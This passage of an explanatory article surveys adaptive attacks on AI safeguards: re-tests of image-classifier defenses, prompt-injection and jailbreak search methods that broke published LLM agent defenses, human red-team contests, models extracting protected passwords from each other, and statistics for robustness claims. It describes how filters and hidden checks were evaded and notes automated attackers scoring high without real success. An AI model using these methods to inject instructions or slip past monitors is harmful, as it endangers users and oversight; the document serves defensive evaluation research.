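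One defense that failed only partially used a separate detector for each category. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers had tested it with an attack that was partly aimed at detectors it didn't need to fool. A better-aimed attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 37% for one version and from 30% to 11% for another.

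Tramèr and colleagues published the results for every defense they chose, and twelve of the thirteen original teams confirmed that the new attacks worked. Those teams had the most reason to object, so it is hard to argue that the re-tests were unfair. The thirteen cases don't show that every defense of the period failed, since the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas.

### Training against attacks

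The main approach that survived was adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a classifier on pictures that an attack had altered specifically to fool it. After each adjustment to the classifier, the attack ran again on new pictures, so the classifier always faced changes tuned to its current weaknesses. In mathematical terms, they looked for the classifier settings θ that solve

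min<sub>θ</sub> average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max<sub>δ∈Δ</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ],

where *L* measures how wrong the classifier is. The attack handles the inner maximum by looking for the most damaging allowed change to each picture. Training handles the outer minimum by making the classifier less wrong on the pictures that result.

On CIFAR-10, this classifier labeled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% for the method. The classifier still failed on more than half of the pictures under attack, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was about eight percentage points lower than that of the same network after normal training. But other researchers could rely on this result, unlike the one for the defense that fell from 80% to 30%.

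The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier with a quick one-step attack at this limit, it became resistant to that attack but had no resistance to a stronger one. Adding another defense could also make the classifier easier to fool. One of the thirteen defenses altered how signals pass through the network, and its designers reported 50% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%. The alteration probably interfered with the attack during training as well, so the classifier was never trained on the most damaging pictures.

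### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2019, several of the researchers who ran these re-tests published an evaluation checklist, but even teams that tried to follow it sometimes tested their defenses badly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed these poor tests on the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. They built AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defense as failing on a picture if any of them succeeds. Three of the attacks use the slope, and the fourth makes random changes and checks how the model's scores respond.

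Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their set of four attacks, on 49 classifiers without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight of those. By contrast, the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

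Using several attacks made a large difference. One classifier had an accuracy of 89.48% under the first of the four attacks and 0% under the second. Someone who ran only the first would have considered it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in the study.

RobustBench publicly ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues run the attack on submitted classifiers themselves rather than relying on the designers' results. They exclude defenses that use randomness, give an attack no gradient to follow, or run their own search for each picture, because a standard test can't measure these reliably. The software also flags results that look doubtful. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed classifier, the ranking shows the lower accuracy as well.

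Automating attacks solved only part of the problem. Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. AutoAttack was tested on four of the defenses they studied, and on two of these it succeeded only partly, while their hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be used directly on many detectors. Its creators, Croce and Hein, recommend it as a minimum test for new defenses.

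Progress since then has been slow. *RobustBench* lists a best CIFAR-10 result of about 66.6% from March 2021, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the record to 73.71%. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the altered pictures rather than the classifier, since people also failed to recognize many of the ones it got wrong. The limit of 8 was meant to preserve the correct label, but apparently it doesn't always.

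That classifier was still first in the CIFAR-10 rankings given in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defense yet combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

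## Adaptive attacks on language model safeguards

Researchers who build safeguards for language models have mostly tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, even though defenses in image recognition had failed one after another against attacks designed for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defenses with attacks tuned to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

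The team included Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the re-tests in image recognition, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr and colleagues published the work at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference.

### How the attackers worked

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defense works and has plenty of computing power. They wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defense, and left how efficiently it could be done to later research. The attacker's access ranged from all of the model's internal calculations to only its answers.

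Their automated attacks all repeat the same cycle. A program proposes some candidate attacks, sends them to the defended system, scores the results and uses the best candidates to produce the next batch. The attacks differ in how they come up with new candidates:

- Gradient attacks follow the slope of the model's error, as attacks on image classifiers do. They are unreliable on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a color value can.
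- Reinforcement learning attacks train a language model to write better attacks by rewarding it for progress. This attacker made 32 separate series of five attempts at each target, and it received the methods section of the paper that had introduced the defense.
- Search attacks ask a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts. This attacker could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

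The fourth kind of attack came from people in a public contest. For each defense, Nasr and colleagues chose the methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker that learns from a score sometimes gets a high score without defeating the safeguard.

### What happened to the twelve defenses

Eight of the defenses protect AI agents, models that can use tools such as email and calendars, against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested these defenses on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent does simulated office work while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once, for six of the eight defenses and two underlying models. All figures come from the re-test, so the rates for the fixed attack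 differ from those in the original papers.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
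| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a vendor that tested its filter on this model could truthfully report an attack success rate of 0% even if the filter did nothing. Under adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini did exactly as badly with PromptGuard as without it.

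The gap between the fixed and adaptive columns is partly due to the number of tries, because the fixed attack used one template and the search could make hundreds of attempts. The search rarely needed that many, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defense.

The other defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, which the search attack raised to 96%. RPO, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which defend against jailbreaks and simpler injections, failed 98%, 100% and 100% of the time. When the researchers attacked a model protected by Data Sentinel, it did their task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defense.

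PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 74% without it. Some defenses also helped substantially on GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would overcome this resistance too, and they may be right, but they didn't test it.

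### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. They faced 40 challenges built from AgentDojo, covering ten models and five defenses. Nobody told them which defense they were facing, or whether there was one. They could watch the agent work and try again, and between them they beat every challenge.

Most of the experts' individual attempts failed. In the challenges protected by MELON, at most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model. A vendor could advertise that 97% of expert attacks failed, even though the experts had broken the defense.

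Per-attempt success rates are also a poor way to compare defenses. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A filter is very unlikely to make attacks easier, so the difference probably reflects who tried each challenge and how much practice they had.

On 29 scenarios that both the search program and the participants attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison somewhat favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and a success by any of them counted, while the program had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. So automated search was already about as good as a strong contestant in 2025, but a developer who relied on it alone would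 have missed weaknesses in nearly a third of these scenarios.

### Why the defenses had looked strong

Tuned instructions look strong because developers write them with particular attacks in mind. RPO uses software to find the wording that best blocks a set of known attacks. But the model must still determine which text in its input to follow, and a new attack can lead it to follow the wrong text in a new way. Nasr and colleagues noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defenses and those that worked without them.

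In a small example from *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026), a language model reported the verdict of a separate logic program, and injected text was meant to make it report the opposite. A stricter instruction to the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 14%, but an attack written to get around that instruction raised it to 43%. A second tailored attack reached only 22%, so a tester who had tried only that one would have judged the defense much more effective.

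Training on known attacks has a similar weakness. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign used attacks that their designers had mostly prepared in advance, and the resulting models resisted attacks of those types. The image classifiers that held up had trained against fresh attacks instead. Google had somewhat better results with Gemini. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that training on adversarial examples made the model harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities, although they considered it clearly insufficient on its own.

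The four filters in the study are classifiers. Three are small ones trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks, and they recognize text that resembles those attacks. Many successful injections looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many real office messages. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

Hidden checks depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat while it reads outside text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. This catches text that throws the model off completely, but an attack can redirect the real task without changing the check's result. The attacker didn't discover this at first. Its scores were uniformly low early in training, then rose quickly once it found a few attempts that partly worked.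 If the test had been stopped early, evaluators could have reported that the defense held.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trace all four failures to one cause. Each defense checks whether the outside text looks or behaves like an attack, but the attacker controls that text and can reword it, keeping the same goal, until the defense no longer detects the attack. They argue that a defense should instead check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

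### Other tests with adaptive attackers

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, which appeared several months before *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used 100 test cases, half of which aimed to steal data and half to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorized payment. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. A trained detector that caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

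The agents ran on two small open-weight models, and the attacker had access to the internals of both the model and the defense, so these rates are weak evidence about commercial products. The attacks had also become stronger in general. On the Llama 3 agent, the original attack had worked only 9% of the time with no defense, so the rise to over 50% doesn't measure how much the defenses had contributed.

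A third group, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), tested newer commercial models in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They had the models attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as trying to get a protected password out of an assistant. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's responses from earlier rounds, but the defender had no memory of those rounds.

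| Defender | Attacker succeeded in the first round | Attacker succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives slightly higher final rates, 8.3% to 19.0%.) The rates were still rising when the contests stopped at round 15. With only one attempt per scenario, three models would have looked nearly perfect.

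Fifteen attempts will usually succeed more often than one even if the attacker learns nothing, so the table alone doesn't show that adapting helped. Jain and colleagues tested this in three scenarios. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Without that history, it won none, though it still had 15 attempts. At least in these scenarios, learning from refusals mattered far more than repetition.

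Memory also helped defenders. In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 57% of contests against defenders with no memory and 31% against defenders that could see the earlier rounds. The bank can't rely on this unless its chatbot remembers customers between conversations, because an attacker can start a new one.

The overall rates also hide large differences between scenarios. When Jain and colleagues ran more contests in two of them, Opus gave up the protected password in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3. In a scenario where the attacker forged a reviewer's approval of a paper, Gemini fell for it in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. In a follow-up test, an extra paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later additions stopped every forgery from working but made no difference to how often they gave up the password. A vendor that showed only the forgery scenario,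 before and after adding the paragraph, would have made the defense look more effective than it was.

He and colleagues directly measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for seven defenses, most of which Nasr and colleagues had also tested. For each defense, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, the success rate averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

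Those averages probably overstate the effect of adapting, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases they had picked as vulnerable. But 41.8% is far below the success rate Nasr and colleagues achieved against several of the same defenses. The models and the attacks differed, so how much an "adaptive" success rate shows about a defense depends on how strong the attacker was.

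JBShield, a defense that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, passed one adaptive test but failed a later one. Its designers modified an attack to evade it and reported a 0% success rate for that attack on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) developed three versions of their own attack, studying where each fell short before building the next. The final version succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the configuration where it worked best.

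### Objections to these tests

Critics can fairly say that no real attacker has an unlimited budget. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense isn't secure in any serious sense if someone can break it with a day's work on rented computers. That is a good standard for a claim that a defense can't be broken, but a bank may only need a defense that costs more to break than a stolen balance is worth.

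The attacks in these studies often used a modest number of queries. A few dozen were typically enough against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 15 rounds exposed weaknesses in newer models. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive injection attacks on coding agents. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

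Account monitoring could cut off a bank customer who makes a hundred suspicious attempts. It does less against prompt injection, because an attacker can practice on a separate account, or on another company's copy of the same product, and plant only the finished attack where the victim's chatbot will read it. A successful attack does seem to be reusable, at least on the same model. When Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of attacks that had already worked, the attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials on the same model but only 12% on a different one.

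Another objection is that some of the attackers had inside knowledge. The search attack on filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial product wouldn't normally reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested how much such knowledge mattered for MELON. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any knowledge of the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of how MELON worked, so secrecy helped a little. The contest participants beat every defense without knowing which ones they faced.

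Shi and colleagues used a more limited attacker in their tests of Gemini. The attacker couldn't change the user's request and didn't know what private data the model held, so it had to write injections that would work for many users. Many defenses that did well on Google's fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks.

Nasr and colleagues accept a third objection, that filters still stop unsophisticated attackers and cost little to install. The bank's curious relative will probably copy an old jailbreak from the internet, and PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A vendor could honestly sell such a filter as protection against casual misuse, but the fixed test provides almost no evidence that it would stop the fraud ring.

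A newer model's resistance to old attacks doesn't show that it can resist attacks adapted to it. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, that injections from an earlier public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people wrote those injections to beat other models, so they are a static test set when used against a new one.

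Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker, in which 16 copies of a language model work in teams and share notes on what has worked. They ran it on 100 scenarios, and the copies shared a limit of 320 attempts per scenario. Using Gemini 4 Argon, the attacker beat five of the seven models tested in at least 94 scenarios each. It beat the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon itself, in 34 scenarios.

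The attack success rate depended greatly on the strength of the attacker. Three older Gemini models, each given 150 attempts per scenario, never beat Gemini 4 Argon. With the same number of attempts, Argon succeeded against itself in 13 scenarios. If Google had tested Argon only with the older models as attackers, it would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

The 34% doesn't measure the risk to Google's customers. The attacks tried to make the model use unrelated, mostly harmless tools, and attacks that tried to make it send money might succeed less often. Google had also switched off the defenses that normally surround the model. In a separate test with those defenses on, a different attacker succeeded against the weaker Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, but it had only 25 attempts at each.

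### Defenses that kept some or all of their protection

A few defenses have done well against adaptive attacks so far. He et al. trained a model to check, before each step, that its next action serves the user's request. They trained it on attacks from a program that earned extra reward for variety, so that it wouldn't keep seeing the same trick. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.9% and 3.8% on two small models. Derya and Sunar built a replacement for JBShield that checks for inconsistencies across several layers of the model. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing.

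Both results come from the people who designed the defense. JBShield's designers had also attacked their own defense and found no weaknesses, so someone else should test these two before a buyer relies on them.

Other defenses put ordinary program code between the model and its tools instead of trying to recognize attacks. The code decides which actions to allow, no matter what the model has read. CaMeL, for example, plans its steps from the user's request before it reads any outside text, then tracks where each piece of data came from. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers reported no successful injections of the kind it covers, while the agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their search tests because text that arrives after the plan is fixed can't add a step to it, so the attacks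 were bound to fail in most of the scenarios.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. They ran it on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

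The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests that it wasn't very good. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that in disguising the attack from the part of Progent that updates the permissions, they may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. They work for a security startup that builds tools of this type, and they describe their result as one data point about one attack on one weak model.

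In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes a design in which every input carries a trust level based on its source, and only a sufficiently trusted source can cause an action. There are few enough trust levels that a program can check every combination, which proves that untrusted text can never trigger an action by itself, provided the surrounding software labels each source correctly. No such proof covers what the model writes, so Shkolnikov tested that part. The model's success rate at resisting injections fell from 94% on a fixed test to 87% under adaptive attack.

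Simple code can sometimes also protect text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking program that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine differently protected systems. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The one that held used ordinary code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This works best when the designers know exactly what must never appear, as the bank does with other customers' balances.

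Strict limits on an agent can also make it useless. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) compared their system with 13 others on several public tests. The table shows some results from AgentDyn, one of these tests, in which the agent has to adjust its plans to what it finds along the way.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% |
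| Tool Filter | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Progent | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| RATION | 1.4% | 57.3% |

Tool Filter picks the tools an agent may use before it starts work. It stopped every attack, but it also kept the agent from completing any task. RATION takes explicit limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, and adds others based on how much activity similar tasks have needed in the past. It did far better here, but these attacks weren't tuned to it, and on the hardest of the four tests they still succeeded 16.5% of the time, down from 38.7%.

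Some jobs are hard to protect in this way because the agent has to act on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reads emails and adds any meetings they mention to the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action, but people who see many such requests tend to stop reading them. Controls on actions also don't prevent false statements. If the bank's chatbot can look up only the logged-in customer's account, a planted document can't make it fetch anyone else's balance, but it might still make the chatbot tell that customer to call a fraudster's phone number.

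## How many tests a robustness claim needs

Passing every test doesn't prove that a safeguard never fails, but it does let the bank use a short formula to calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

Suppose a safeguard fails against a share *p* of attacks, and testers draw *n* attacks independently at random. The safeguard blocks all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a clean result like this is very unlikely, so seeing one counts against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

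1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the clean result. For more than about 30 tests, it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests, all without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
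| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound means that if the safeguard's failure rate were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have found at least one failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound.

One refusal is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%, and even that bound assumes the attack was chosen at random, which the vendor's showcase example was not. In the vendor's later test, the safeguard blocked 495 of 500 attacks, a failure rate of 1% with an upper bound of about 2.1%. At that upper bound, the bank's chatbot could leak a balance about twice a month if it faces 100 attacks a month. Blocking all 500 would lower the bound to 0.6%, or about seven leaks a year. To support a claim of less than one expected leak in ten years, the vendor would need about 36,000 tests without a failure.

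A good safeguard can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 tests. Testers can allow for this by planning more tests. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, they need 473 tests if they accept one failure and 628 if they accept two.

### Zero breaks among 183 people

None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's two-month bounty found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one test, the upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed is 1.6%. At that rate, the 339 participants in the public demo would have produced five or six breaks. They produced one, two or four, depending on what counts. Two equally strong systems could have produced these results.

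The comparison is only illustrative, because the systems and rules differed. Anthropic reports that the bounty prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product. The company also picked the bounty's participants from 800 applicants, while the demo was open to the public.

The bound also depends on what counts as a test. Anthropic invited 405 people and called 183 active because they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked at least three times. Counting all 405 lowers the bound to 0.7%, or two or three breaks among 339 people. Anthropic's average estimate of the effort was 4,720 hours. If each hour counts as a test, the bound is one break per 1,600 hours, which would allow just over two breaks in the demo's 3,700 hours.

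Even the count of zero depends on a judgment. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic excluded the report because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is fair for a claim about the classifier, but someone buying the whole system would probably count it as a break. With one break among 183, the bound rises to 2.6%, or about nine among 339. If Anthropic had required seven of the ten questions instead of all ten, nine reports would have qualified.

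### What spoils the simple bound

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the vendor's 500 prompts are really 50 requests in ten wordings each. If there are *m* prompts in each group and their results have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.5, the 500 prompts are worth about 91, and the bound after a perfect score is 3.2% instead of 0.6%.

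Repeated attacks on the same request are also correlated. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, an attacking program made three attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B with no safeguards, the results of attempts at the same request had a correlation of 0.62, so the 300 attempts were worth only about 134 independent ones. On Llama-2-7B, a stack of seven safeguards stopped all 300 attempts. The simple upper bound on the attack success rate is then 1.0%, but it would be 3.0% if the three attempts at each request always ended the same way. The paper rightly describes this result as no successful attack found within the search budget, not as a measured zero.

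Stopping when the results look good is another problem. Imagine a safeguard that fails exactly 1% of the time. It has a 5.0% chance of getting through 299 tests without a failure and so wrongly appearing to be better than that. Now suppose the vendor sees one failure and extends the test to 473, then sees another and extends it to 628. Each of these lengths would have been fine if the vendor had chosen it in advance. But by giving itself three chances to stop, the vendor has raised the probability of a wrong pass to 9.3%, and further extensions would raise it more. (Stopping early during a clean run is harmless, provided the vendor uses the actual number of tests in the formula and hasn't thrown away an earlier run.)

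The study of layered safeguards could have reached an unsupported conclusion from too few runs. It tested whether pairs of safeguards fail on the same requests more often than two runs of one attack succeed on the same requests with no safeguard. After two runs on Llama-2, the correlation between the runs was 0.504 and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which would have confirmed the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the average correlation between runs to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. Because the estimates varied so much, the researchers drew no conclusion for Llama-2.

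Trying many safeguards and reporting the best has a similar effect. If a vendor tests 20 versions of a filter, all with a true failure rate of 1%, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes all 299 tests. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of versions, which in this case about doubles the number of tests each version needs.

Finally, the grader can miss successful attacks. If it recognizes only a share *t* of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*nt*). In the layered-safeguards study, the automatic grader caught 69% of the successes that a human reader found in a sample of mostly difficult answers. At that rate, 300 tests with no detected successes would rule out only failure rates above 1.4%. The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 answers. Treating those refusals as blocked attacks would have missed the 167 that a second grader counted as successful.

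False alarms also add up over a long test. If each blocked attack has a 1% chance of being scored as a success, even a perfect safeguard has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 tests with no recorded successes, so a person has to check the apparent successes before anyone can use the bound.

### A tool for deciding when to stop

Testers often want to stop early because long tests are expensive. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute released a free tool for this called optstop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains that the tool recalculates during a test how precisely the results so far determine a model's score, and stops once the estimate is precise enough. It can also stop when further testing barely improves the precision.

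The tool uses Bayesian statistics, starting from a rough prior belief about the score and updating it with each result. The update depends only on the prior and the results, not on why the tester stopped, so checking the results repeatedly doesn't invalidate it. However, this requires a suitable statistical model and test items in random order. If the easy attacks come first, the tool may stop before it reaches the hard ones.

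Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, most with 200 test items and ten attempts at each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, and its scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The settings included mathematics, science questions and writing, but none tested a safeguard.

Robustness claims concern rates close to zero, where stopping early is most dangerous. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that the purpose of a test can be to find a single rare success. optstop therefore requires an estimate five times as precise when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. But the lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so this stricter requirement never applied there, and Pilditch tested it separately.

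The intervals may also be too narrow. In a simulation with pass-or-fail results, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch says the tool guarantees a narrow interval, not how often the interval contains the true value. The bank could reasonably use the tool to save money on a first comparison of vendors. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, the bank would need a far stricter precision target than the one in these trials, which would remove much of the saving.

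### From a thousand tests to a million uses

Even 1,000 tests without a safeguard failure are consistent with 3,000 failures in a million attacks. Testers can learn more from the same prompts by measuring how close each one came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the probability that a prompt produces the forbidden result its elicitation probability. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 3,000 will almost certainly not produce that result in a single test, but knowing the probability still helps testers estimate what might happen with more prompts.

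The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, forecast the elicitation probability of the most dangerous prompt in a much larger collection. They estimate this probability, *p*, for every prompt in a small test and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). For many kinds of data, extreme value theory predicts that the highest scores rise by a nearly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger collection.

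The table shows an invented example in which the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the rest.

| Number of prompts | Success probability of the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models before and after safety training. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the most dangerous of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecast was too low 72% of the time.

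The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been large. In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities, but a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time.

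The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. It also depends heavily on ten prompts, and those ten may be unusual. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for a set of prompts more than 1,000 times the size of the test set, because that would have cost too much. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a million uses is therefore at the limit of what they checked, and forecasting to a billion is well beyond it.

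Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling is slow. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests with greedy decoding, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times. For Phi-4, another small model, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automatic grader judged the answers, and it had 10,000 chances per request to flag a harmless answer by mistake, so the true increases may be much smaller.

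Angell and colleagues then used a technique called importance sampling to estimate the probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They altered the model to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10 in the altered model and 1 in 100,000 in the real one, it counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average over all samples estimates the real model's failure rate. With 500 samples, the technique could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's internals, so the vendor may be able to use it, but the bank probably can't.

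In the same study, rewording a request with no intent to attack the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A robustness claim therefore shouldn't rely on any one prompt.

### Why the failure rates of stacked filters can't be multiplied

A vendor might try to avoid thousands of tests by combining two filters and multiplying their miss rates, which works only if the misses are independent. If each filter misses 1% of attacks, multiplying gives a combined miss rate of 1 in 10,000, and the vendor could support each 1% figure with 299 tests.

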